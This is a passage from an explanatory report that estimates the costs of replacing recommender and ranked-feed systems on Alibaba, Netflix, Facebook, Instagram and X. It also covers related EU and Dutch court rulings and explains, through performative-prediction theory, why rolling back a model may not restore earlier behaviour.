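Homepage recommendations brought in only about 13% of sales across the two channels, so losing them entirely could not have cost more than that. When the homepage got worse, many customers searched for what they wanted, and search made up for 52.8% of the lost sales value. Combined sales across the two channels fell by about 5%, or 9% measured in orders.

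The 5% loss is quite uncertain because a few large purchases can move the average. The true rise in search sales could plausibly be anywhere from zero, which would make the combined loss about 11%, to twice the estimate, which would mean no loss. The increase in orders from search is estimated much more precisely, so the 9% fall in orders is more reliable. Neither figure includes purchases that reached Alibaba by other routes.

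The popularity-based homepage showed 91% fewer clothes, but customers viewed 9% more clothes through search. It also showed more than four times as many groceries and pieces of furniture, and customers viewed 26% more of those through search. The clothes shoppers probably already knew what they wanted, while some of the grocery and furniture shoppers got the idea from the homepage. A recommender can therefore create demand that search would not replace.

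The losses also fell unevenly on sellers. CKGSB reports that the homepage went from showing 4 million different products to about 280,000, with the top 1,000 taking up 90% of the space. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their homepage sales, compared with 79% for leading sellers. Alibaba could perhaps withstand a 5% loss for a while, but a small shop that relied on the homepage might not be able to withstand its own losses.

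The experiment tested a fallback, since customers still saw products on the homepage and the search engine worked as before. If Alibaba had also halted search, customers would have lost the tool most used to buy things. The fallback's low cost depended on customers having another system to use.

### When adverts lose their targeting

Platforms funded by advertising also depend on the system that chooses the adverts. Advertising provides more than 97% of Meta's revenue. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) tested what happens on Facebook when the adverts no longer fit the user. They recruited 1,810 US users, who installed a browser extension on their computers. For one group, the extension replaced each advert with one that Facebook had shown to somebody else, and for another, it hid most adverts. Each of the two groups had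 its own control group, and the changes lasted up to nineteen weeks.

When users saw other people's adverts, clicks on adverts fell by 0.25 standard deviations, a quarter of the typical spread between users. Over the longer run, active time on Facebook and the amount of content people viewed both fell by 13%, even though the posts themselves were unchanged. This suggests that well-chosen adverts do more than earn money from people's attention, because bad ones can reduce that attention.

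Revenue would probably fall by more than 13%, because advertisers would also pay less for badly targeted adverts. If the time users spent fell by 13% and the price of each advert fell by a hypothetical 20%, revenue would fall by about 30%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept the advertisers' side fixed, so they did not measure how the price would change. In their simulations, advertising is more profitable than subscriptions mainly because a platform can charge advertisers different rates to reach different users, which it could hardly do without targeting.

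Hiding adverts had a much weaker effect on users. The extension cut the share of adverts in the feed by 82%, but active time rose by only 6%. A platform that stopped its advert system completely would therefore keep its audience but lose nearly all its income. Switching off advert selection could easily cost it more than switching to a cruder ranking of posts.

### Why the true loss could be larger or smaller

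None of these experiments fully measures the revenue a firm would lose if it switched every user to a simpler system. The Netflix studies measure viewing, but a subscriber who watches 12% less still pays the same fee until they cancel. The 12% is not an estimate of lost revenue, and it matches the placeholder in the earlier stopping rule only by coincidence. Engagement and revenue can also move in opposite directions. For example, removing adverts from Facebook would increase engagement but reduce revenue.

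The Alibaba experiment ran for only one day, and Netflix's test of older software for two months, so both could miss users who leave later. Cancellations are hard to study because they are rare. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated that if half the members in a test stay, Netflix needs about two million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in retention. Yet a service that lost an extra 0.1% of its members every month would be about 1.2% smaller after a year. Short tests can also exaggerate the losses, because existing users may dislike any change at first and then get used to it.

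Holdouts, which keep a small random group off a system, miss some effects that appear only when everyone switches. Satisfied members recommend Netflix to their friends, and those friends are mostly outside the test. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt guessed from comparisons between countries, which they admitted were unreliable, that a change that keeps more members might attract a similar number of new ones. If so, a test that counts only cancellations would miss about half the effect. A popularity list might also get worse once everyone used it. In a small test, the list benefits from the varied choices of people who still have personalized recommendations, but after a full switch it would mostly reflect its own earlier suggestions.

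A platform that gives up personalisation alone can lose users to rivals that keep it, whereas a rule covering every platform would leave users fewer places to go. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little sign that users shown badly targeted adverts moved to X or Reddit, but a worse feed might be a stronger reason to leave than worse adverts.

A firm that made the switch for all its users would also have time to adapt. Yuan and colleagues suggest that platforms facing strict privacy rules could make the search box more prominent. Alibaba might recover more of its lost sales that way than it did in a one-day test with an unchanged design.

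## What happens when a ranked feed is replaced by a chronological one

The Netflix and Alibaba experiments tested substitutes such as lists of popular items, so they are only a rough guide to what a social platform would lose by switching to a chronological feed. Researchers have tested that switch directly on users of Facebook, Instagram and X. People generally used the platforms less without ranking, but the estimates vary widely, and revenue rose in Facebook's own test.

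### More scrolling, more adverts

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users, or about a million people. The results became public only because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of internal documents in 2021. Kantrowitz (2021) reported on the experiment in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*.

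Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes the main findings. Engagement dropped significantly. People hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on them. But they also scrolled further looking for something interesting and saw more adverts, so Facebook earned more from them.

The test feed still included pages that users don't follow, so it wasn't purely chronological. *Facebook News Feed Only Showing a Few Posts 2018* (2022), an anonymous blog's repost of Kantrowitz's report, adds that the researcher kept an early stage of the software that screens posts for harmful content. Measures of harmful content still rose sharply. Exchanges between friends, which Facebook was then trying to encourage, fell by 20%. Visits were declining when the researcher wrote up the test, which was still running.

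That decline matters because advertising revenue is roughly

revenue = visits × adverts seen per visit × price per advert

Suppose that switching off ranking immediately raises the number of adverts seen per visit by 10%, but visits then fall by 1% a month. If prices stay the same, revenue starts 10% higher, drops below its old level in the tenth month and is 14% below it after two years. These numbers are invented, but they show how a short test could find a gain even when a longer test would find a loss. They also suggest that a platform could switch to a chronological feed for a few days and lose little or no advertising revenue.

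Other leaked documents support the idea that people use Facebook less when their feeds aren't ranked. ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021), which summarises Washington Post reporting, describes a 2014 internal report called "Feed ranking is good". The report found that users without ranking spent less time in their feeds, posted less and logged in less often. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation that made a stronger claim, that use and engagement drop immediately wherever Facebook disables ranking.

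The employee who wrote the presentation also noticed that ranking changes whom people befriend. A good ranker hides posts from dull acquaintances, so users can add more of them with almost no effect on what they see. If Facebook then turns the ranker off, posts from all of those acquaintances appear in the feed. Some of the posts that people hid in the 2018 test may have come from friends they would never have added if the feed had always been chronological.

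### Three months without ranking

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, ran a longer and much better documented experiment with Meta's cooperation. Iyer (2023) describes the method in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In August 2020, Facebook and Instagram invited some adult US users to take part through a message at the top of their feeds. Those who agreed answered up to five surveys and let the researchers track what they did elsewhere online. From 24 September to 23 December, a period that included the presidential election, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first while a control group kept the ranked feed.

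*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that people in the control group spent 73% more time per day on the platform than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore reduced their time by about 21% (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Iyer gives the reduction as 73%, apparently by mistaking the control group's figure for the difference between the groups. The participants were unusually heavy users, probably because people who visit often were more likely to see the invitation, and lighter users might react differently.

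Some of the lost time went to rivals. Over the whole study, people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok (an extra 2.19 hours) and 20% more on YouTube (an extra 5.63 hours), or about five more minutes a day in total. This is worse for Meta than losing the same time to sleep or television, because it helps competitors that also sell advertising.

The posts people saw changed as well. The Center reports these average shares of participants' feeds, and how far date order changed them:

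| Type of content | Share on Facebook | Change on Facebook | Share on Instagram | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, showing posts in chronological order almost halved the amount of uncivil content but let through far more content from untrustworthy sources. Ranking had evidently been promoting provocative posts while also limiting the reach of sources with a poor record. Replacing it with chronological order ends that promotion but also removes the limit on unreliable sources, which harms users unless the platform filters those sources separately.

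Guess and colleagues found that switching to a chronological feed had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Three months may have been too short for an effect to appear. Iyer points out that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so ranking continued to influence which posts they passed on to participants.

Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Michael Wagner, the professor appointed to observe the collaboration, said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. But he judged the studies rigorous and carefully checked, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

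### A control group that kept changing

Meta altered the ranked feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Because of these changes, which Guess and colleagues had not reported, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranked one. This could make ordinary ranking look better at limiting misinformation than it is.

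Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

By a rough calculation, if the measures lowered the control group's exposure by 24% throughout the study, the chronological feed would have raised exposure by about 28% compared with the ordinary feed, rather than 68.8%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began only on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues looked at links to news outlets with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with at least two reports against them.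 Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect of Meta's measures, which would make the correction larger.

Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers could not have learned from this that the system had changed partway through. The dispute has little bearing on the 21% fall in time spent. The emergency measures probably made the ranked feed less engaging, in which case the gap between the chronological feed and Meta's normal feed would be wider than the experiment found.

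The emergency measures are evidence that Meta can control its feed. The company changed its main ranking system dozens of times during an election without taking it offline, and later changed it back. Some employees said that Meta dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth, according to a book that Bagchi and colleagues cite. If so, Meta could have kept a more cautious feed but chose growth instead.

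### Switching in both directions on X

Everyone in the Meta experiment started with a ranked feed, so the experiment could measure only what happens when ranking stops. A fuller experiment was possible on X because in 2023 its users could choose between "For you", a ranked feed that was the default, and "Following", a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, without X's help. Of these users, 76% were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

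The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This created four groups, because people who had started on either feed could be assigned to keep it or switch to the other. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table compares the people who switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed. "SD" stands for standard deviation.

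| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD* |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points* |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD* |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Turning ranking on made people use X more and moved some of their political views to the right. They gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Neither turning ranking on nor turning it off affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. Most of the shift in views seems to have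 come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Turning ranking off did not move people's views back, most likely because ranking had changed whom they followed. X's ranked feed showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer from news organisations. Some users who saw the activists' posts began following them, so the activists also appeared in those users' chronological feeds.

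Gauthier and colleagues examined the chronological feeds of people who had just spent seven weeks with a ranked feed. Those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Within minutes, X could therefore return users to chronological order, but their feeds could still differ from the ones they had before ranking.

This also explains why the X experiment could detect a political effect that the Meta study would have missed. Suppose that years of ranking lead someone to follow ten activists. In an experiment like Meta's, that person would follow the same ten activists whichever group they were assigned to. Comparing the groups shows what ranking adds after the experiment starts, but its earlier effects are present in both groups and cancel out. The X experiment included people who were not using ranking at the start,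 so the researchers could observe its effects as they appeared.

Many of the users who had opted out of Twitter's ranked feed had probably used it before, because Twitter introduced ranking in 2016 and made it the default. That earlier exposure would tend to make the effect of turning ranking on look smaller than it would be for someone who had never used it.

A more serious objection is that the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more often college graduates, and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. Someone who deliberately avoids ranking might react to it more strongly than someone who had never thought about it.

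The asymmetry is also much clearer for political views than for engagement. If turning ranking off undid the effect of turning it on, views should have moved by about −0.12 SD. The estimate was +0.02, with a margin of error from roughly −0.03 to +0.06, so a full reversal is very unlikely. Engagement rose by 0.14 when ranking was turned on and fell by 0.06 when it was turned off, a difference small enough to be chance. The two effects on engagement may well be about the same size.

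### What reverting would cost

The three experiments give a platform's managers quite different answers:

| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Feed with almost no ranking | Newest posts first | Newest posts from followed accounts |
| Length | Unfinished when reported | Three months | About seven weeks |
| Effect on use | More scrolling, less engagement, fewer visits | About 21% less time | Small fall, possibly none |
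| Effect on revenue | Increase | Not measured | Not measured |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Meta logged every minute that participants spent on its apps, whereas Gauthier and colleagues asked people how much they used X. Someone who cuts a daily visit from thirty minutes to twenty-four spends a fifth less time on X, but might truthfully answer in a survey that they still use it every day. The small effect on X is therefore compatible with a noticeable drop in viewing time.

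Payment may also have hidden some of the loss. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to keep a feed that many of them had not chosen, which gave them a reason to stay on X that people in Facebook's 2018 test did not have. The X users also knew that the change was temporary, so some may have tolerated seven weeks of a dull feed that they would have abandoned after a year.

The platforms differ too. On X, many people follow journalists, politicians and sports accounts that post all day, so a chronological feed has plenty of new posts. X also had a chronological feed already, which a quarter of the participants preferred. Facebook users follow relatives and former classmates, whose posts are less frequent and less interesting. Chronological order would work even worse for Reels, Meta's stream of short videos, because most people would soon run out of videos from accounts they follow.

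The default matters because most people never change it. The Meta participants who switched to a chronological feed were all leaving the feed they were used to, as were the X users who had ranking turned off. But 24% of the X sample had already chosen the chronological feed, and they used X slightly more often than the rest. A platform that offers a chronological feed to people who want it will lose less than one that imposes it on everybody.

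The 21% fall in time spent is the best available starting point for estimating the cost of a long switch on Facebook or Instagram. If revenue fell in proportion, the hypothetical firm in the earlier stopping rule would lose 21% of its revenue under the fallback rather than the 12% assumed there. A ten-hour switch would then cost it $23 million, up from $14 million. The switch would be worth making if harms reached about $7.7 million an hour, which is still less than a quarter of the threshold for a full halt.

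The 21% figure may be too pessimistic for a switch that short, since the 2018 test found that people saw more adverts at first. It could be too optimistic for a permanent change, because the Meta study lasted only three months and moved only a small group to the chronological feed. Their friends kept the ranked feed and went on posting for an audience that ranking had helped them find. If everyone lost ranking, creators might post less because fewer people would see their work, which would also make the chronological feed worse.

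### What the law makes platforms offer

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use personal data to predict what somebody will like (profiling). A chronological feed meets this requirement, and so would a list of the most popular posts. Article 27 requires platforms to make the setting easy to find and change.

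Meta offered a feed not based on profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but the apps switched users back to the profiled feed each time they closed them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 and then sued Meta in Amsterdam. On 2 October 2025, a few weeks before a national election, the district court ruled for the group and ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice of feed and make the option easy to reach, including in Reels.

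The court reasoned that asking people to make the same choice repeatedly wears them down, an effect it called "choice fatigue" (quoted in Fabbri 2026, *Ineffective by design*). It gave Meta two weeks to comply. Meta replied that the order would require radical changes to its platforms and take at least six to twelve months.

Meta took about three months to make the changes, after telling a court that it would need at least twice as long. An appeals court suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta says that it made the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March while the company fixed bugs. Fabbri takes Meta's estimate, together with its argument that any order should lapse after the election, as a sign that it never intended to comply. Meta's lawyers may also have given a cautious estimate that its engineers then beat. Either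 way, the difference is a good reason to be suspicious of such estimates.

The work was also less drastic than replacing the ranked feed. Meta already had a feed without profiling and only had to make the setting persist and put it where people would find it. This still took months, though the company can disable minor features in seconds, which shows how much the speed of a change depends on having built the control in advance.

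On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the ruling. It left the penalty for non-compliance at €100,000 a day but doubled the maximum to €10 million, because it thought the original limit was too weak an incentive for a company of Meta's size. Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million. Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it broke the law in that appeal, but said it would contest the finding in separate proceedings. Fabbri reports that Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on procedural grounds. If Meta wins, Dutch users may get the same feed settings as people in the rest of the EU.

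Bits of Freedom also complained that users who choose the feed without profiling lose useful features. The courts did not rule on this because the group had not attached a specific claim to it. A platform can therefore comply with the order and still give users a reason to return to the ranked feed.

Two US states have gone further for children. Unless a parent consents, New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both signed in 2024, restrict feeds that use minors' personal data to select posts. The New York law was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalized its rules. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block the California law. These laws change the default for a whole group of users, so their effect on use should be closer to that of the Meta experiment than to that of a voluntary setting.

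The cost of a voluntary setting depends on how many people choose it. According to Fabbri, the European Commission invited bids in August 2025 for research into how often users switch to a recommender without profiling, so it evidently did not know then. The 24% on X is a useful guide, but it comes from active American users of a platform that put the two feeds side by side. If 24% of Facebook's users made the same choice and each spent 21% less time there, total time would fall by about 5%. The people who opted in would probably mind losing ranking less than the average user, which would make the fall smaller. But the X users who had chosen date order used the platform more when the researchers switched ranking on, so Meta still has a financial reason to make the option hard to find.

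## Why restoring an old model may not restore the old behaviour

A rollback restores a model's code and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and engineers can check that both match the saved copy. But the system's behaviour also depends on the data it now receives, the people who use it, and those who supply its posts, products or loan applications. The newer model may have changed all of these while it was running, much as ranking on X changed whom users followed.

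### Records left behind by the newer model

Many models retrain on recent records, so a restored model may soon learn from data that the newer one helped produce. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the people or data that later shape its inputs or training. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review 84 works on such loops and describe several ways they arise.

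A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so rejecting applicants leaves gaps in its records. Suppose a new model rejects almost all self-employed applicants for a year, and the bank then restores the old one. If the bank retrains the old model on that year's loans, the data will include almost no self-employed borrowers, so the model's predictions about them may also be poor.

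Retraining a restored model on recent records can also mislead it. Hospitals use models to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, and offer extra care to those at high risk. When the care works, the records show patients flagged as high-risk staying well. If a hospital then restores an older model that flags fewer of these patients, and retrains it on those records, the model may underestimate the risk of readmission for patients who no longer get the extra care. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes a similar loop in a deployed system that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of treatment. Outreach decisions made with the system become part of the patient histories used to train the next model.

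A field test suggests that data from one recommender can change what another recommends. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied a global recommender with millions of users. Some countries received a new algorithm that promoted recently published content, while others kept the old one. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, people engaged more with the promoted content where their viewing had previously overlapped more with viewing in the countries that received the new one. The old algorithm had apparently learned about recent content from the new one's users. Brennan and colleagues compared behaviour before and during the test, and acknowledge that this evidence is not fully rigorous.

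When two algorithms train on pooled data, each one's performance depends partly on data the other generates, a problem that has been called symbiosis bias. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, points out that the pooled data match neither what the old algorithm would have produced alone nor what the new one would have. An old model that has been running beside a new one may therefore behave differently even though its code hasn't changed.

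Feedback can make the newer model look better than it is. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) discusses a model that predicts house prices and learns from sales that followed its own recommendations. If buyers and sellers trust it enough, prices move towards its predictions and its measured errors shrink. A firm that then restored an older model could see errors rise and wrongly conclude that the older model was a poorer model of the housing market.

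### People who have adapted

Borrowers, sellers and creators learn what a model scores highly and adjust to it. Loan applicants change how they use their credit cards, and jobseekers rewrite their CVs to suit screening software. These adjustments take time to make and to undo. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, note that an applicant may need months to build up the credit history that a new model scores highly. If the bank restores its old model the day after the applicant has built up that history, the applicant still has it and may lack whatever the old model scored highly.

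Some people also hear about changes later than others. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, simulated this using credit records from 18,357 people. They created three identical groups, except that one responded to each new lending model immediately, one responded a round late and one responded two rounds late. When the lender retrained every round, the group that responded immediately received 2.37% more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the group that responded two rounds late.

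In this set-up, a rollback would succeed completely after three rounds if the lender kept the restored model fixed, because even the slowest group would have responded to it by then. Until then, that group would still be adapting to the withdrawn model. Creators on a video platform may face the same problem if they have spent months making long videos for a ranker that no longer exists.

### Restoring a model and then retraining it

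Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues modelled these effects mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write θ for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model, including who appears in the data and what happens to them.

The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that using the same model at two different times must produce the same data, as if people had no memory of earlier models. Under that assumption, restoring the old model θ also restores the old data distribution *D*(θ), so a rollback works perfectly.

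Even so, the rollback may not last if the firm keeps retraining. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. They show when repeated retraining reaches such a model. The data must not respond too strongly to changes in the model:

distance between *D*(θ) and *D*(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point, including a model that the firm has just restored. Here ε measures how sensitive the data are to changes in the model, γ describes how sharply the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, curves upwards on either side of its minimum, and β is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change.

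In one of their examples, outcomes depend partly on a fixed pattern of strength μ and partly on the model's own predictions. Each retraining changes the parameter as follows:

new θ = μ + ε × old θ

Suppose that μ and ε are both 0.2. A model trained before anybody acted on its predictions has θ = 0.2. Retraining raises θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually 0.25. If the firm restores the original model but keeps retraining, the next update raises θ to 0.24 again, undoing four-fifths of the rollback.

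The more a restored model influences the data it is retrained on, the longer it lasts, because more of those data agree with it. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers a platform where 90% of a click depends on how the model displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. In the simplest version of this theory, each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the restored model and the eventual stable one. About half the difference would be gone after a week of daily retraining.

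Hardt presents this as good news, since the model eventually ranks items by quality despite its influence on clicks. But it also means a firm can't rely on old parameters to keep a system behaving as it did before if the system continues to retrain. Retraining does not change the weights that staff set by hand, such as the value of a comment relative to a like, so restoring those weights would have a more lasting effect.

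The amount of old data a firm keeps also affects how quickly its model recovers. Hardt analyses language models that train partly on text written by earlier models. Suppose a model has learned a distorted picture of real text, and each new batch of training data is 20% real text and 80% text from the latest model. If the developer trains only on the newest batch, the distortion halves in about three rounds. If the developer keeps all the earlier data, and the original pool was as large as one batch, halving the distortion takes about 44 rounds. A developer who restores an old model should therefore consider removing the faulty model's text from the training data.

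These results depend on simplifying assumptions. The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues requires a training loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which large neural networks generally lack. Hardt avoids some of the usual limits on how strongly a model can influence its data, but assumes that part of every outcome is independent of the model and that the model's influence has a mathematically convenient form.

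### When people remember earlier models

Brown and colleagues removed the assumption that people respond only to the current model. In their theory, the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data:

new data = Tr(previous data; θ)

The *transition map*, Tr, describes how a population in a given state responds to a model. Because earlier models helped shape that state, the whole history of models can affect how the population responds now. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of recommender systems, whose users respond to all the recommendations they have received, not just the latest.

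A rollback can still work. Suppose that whenever two populations with different histories face the same model, each round reduces the distance between them to at most ε times what it was, where ε is below 1. Brown and colleagues prove that every model then has one data distribution to which the population eventually returns, whatever its history. A firm that restores an old model and leaves it unchanged will therefore get the old behaviour back if it waits long enough.

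The old behaviour may take a long time to return after a firm restores an old model. In one version of the theory, a fixed share of the behaviour that still reflects earlier models catches up with the current model each round. If that share is 10%, about 35% of the population's behaviour still reflects earlier models after ten rounds, and about 10% does after 22 rounds.

Retraining during this period can prevent the system from settling at all. Brown and colleagues show that retraining is sure to converge if

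ε × (1 + β/γ) < 1

When β and γ are equal, ε must be below 0.5 with retraining, whereas a fixed model needs only an ε below 1. In one of their examples, ε is 0.6, and the population settles around a fixed model, but with retraining each change to the model is 20% larger than the last. They also study a cautious alternative, in which the firm retrains only after the population has nearly settled.

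This suggests that a firm should pause retraining after a rollback, at least until users' behaviour stops changing. But a feed model that stops learning will gradually fall behind changes in news and taste. The firm also can't easily calculate how long to wait. Brown and colleagues say there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone to measure ε.

### An illustration of slow recovery

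A user's list of followed accounts shows how a small change can take a long time to reverse. The numbers in this example are invented. Let *x* be the share of a user's followed accounts that came from recommendations, starting at zero. Each week with ranking on, *x* gains 5% of the remaining share and loses 1% of itself, as the user stops following some recommended accounts or finds others independently:

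with ranking: new *x* = *x* + 0.05 × (1 − *x*) − 0.01 × *x*

When the platform switches ranking off, the gains stop but the 1% weekly loss continues:

without ranking: new *x* = 0.99 × *x*

After 26 weeks of ranking, *x* is about 0.67. Seven weeks after the platform switches ranking off, *x* is still about 0.62, and it takes about 69 weeks to halve. The same user needed only about eight weeks of ranking to reach half of 0.67.

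| Weeks with ranking on | *x* when ranking stops | *x* seven weeks later | Weeks for *x* to fall to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 129 |
| 26 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 258 |
| 52 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 276 |

Most of the delay builds up early. A platform that stops after one week has changed little, but one that stops after four weeks needs about two and a half years to return to its week-one state. Stopping at week 52 instead of week 26 adds only 18 weeks to the recovery, because ranking has made most of its changes by week 26.

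The firm could speed up the recovery by acting on users' follow lists directly. If it asked users to review the accounts they follow, and this raised the weekly loss from 1% to 5%, *x* would halve in about 14 weeks. It could also restore a saved copy of every user's old list, but that would remove accounts that people had come to like, so restoring the old state fully could be worse for users than restoring it partially.

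### Slow recovery and hysteresis

In the example above, *x* always returns towards zero if ranking stays off. A system shows *hysteresis* when it does not return to its earlier state after the cause of the change has gone. In the cases that matter here, the system has two stable states, and once it has been pushed from one to the other, waiting never brings it back. The example cannot show hysteresis because its equation is linear and has a single resting point. *Hysteresis and Stabillity* (2020) explains that simple linear systems can show hysteresis only if they have a continuous range of stable resting points.

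The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a short study. If *x* has fallen only from 0.67 to 0.62 after seven weeks, a noisy survey might not detect the fall. The X experiment also lasted about seven weeks, so its finding that views did not move back is compatible with either.

A self-fulfilling prediction can create two stable states. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, analyse a model whose prediction affects the probability of an event. The event never happens if the model predicts 0 and always happens if it predicts 1, so retraining leaves either prediction unchanged. With the response curve they chose, retraining pushes predictions above about 0.23 towards 1 and lower ones towards 0.

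A rollback can be effective in this situation. Suppose the prediction has risen to 1 and the firm restores a version that predicts 0.1. Retraining then takes the prediction down to 0, where it stays. But if the restored version predicts 0.3, retraining takes the prediction back to 1. The firm can cross the dividing line between these two outcomes because the event depends only on the current prediction and the firm has a saved copy of the old model.

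It has no saved copy of its staff or users. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes how hysteresis could arise in people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is a theory, and Battu chose the numbers to illustrate it rather than estimating them from data. People maintain their ability by investigating and testing things for themselves, and lose it when AI gives them answers instead. The equation is

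rate of change of *z* = η × *s* × *z*^γ × (1 − *z*) − ρ × (1 − *s*) × *z*

Here *z* is ability, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the amount of independent exploration. The values η and ρ control how fast ability grows and decays. In this equation, γ describes how much existing ability helps people rebuild it, and is unrelated to the γ in the retraining condition.

In Battu's illustration, *s* is 0.85 without AI and 0.25 when people rely on it fully. When *s* is below 0.5, ability (*z*) falls towards zero from any starting point. Once people stop using AI, *s* returns to 0.85 and a stable state with *z* at about 0.95 becomes possible again. But people reach it only if *z* is still above a threshold, which is about 0.046 with these values. If *z* is 0.10 when the AI is withdrawn, it recovers, but if it is 0.04, it keeps falling towards zero, and only deliberate retraining or another change in conditions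 can reverse the decline. Battu calls this "structural hysteresis, not merely slow adjustment".

The result depends on γ being greater than 1, which means people find it disproportionately hard to rebuild an ability they have nearly lost. Battu justifies this assumption by pointing out that learning requires mentors, established routines and some existing competence. If γ were less than 1, ability would recover smoothly. The threshold is also very low in this example, so people would have to lose nearly all their ability before the loss became permanent. If the AI encouraged them to explore more, their ability would grow.

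To look for hysteresis, Battu proposes giving randomly chosen groups the same final level of AI assistance after different histories, then testing them on unfamiliar tasks. A difference between the groups would show that history matters. Closing the gap with targeted training would further support the theory. How fast staff lose their skills is a separate, practical question.

### When a rollback restores almost everything

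Many models have little effect on the world they make predictions about. For example, an update might make a postal company's software confuse 1s with 7s in handwritten postcodes, and engineers might restore the previous version after twenty minutes. People's handwriting won't have changed in the meantime, so if the software keeps no memory of earlier parcels and other systems still accept the old version's output, it will read the next postcode exactly as it did before the update. Staff will still have to redirect some parcels and keep the misread postcodes out of the training data.

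Small updates to more influential systems can also change the population only slightly. Brown and colleagues show that the populations that eventually form around two models differ by at most ε/(1 − ε) times the difference between the models. This limit equals the difference between the models when ε is 0.5, but is nine times that difference when ε is 0.9, so even a modest update might have a lasting effect on the population.

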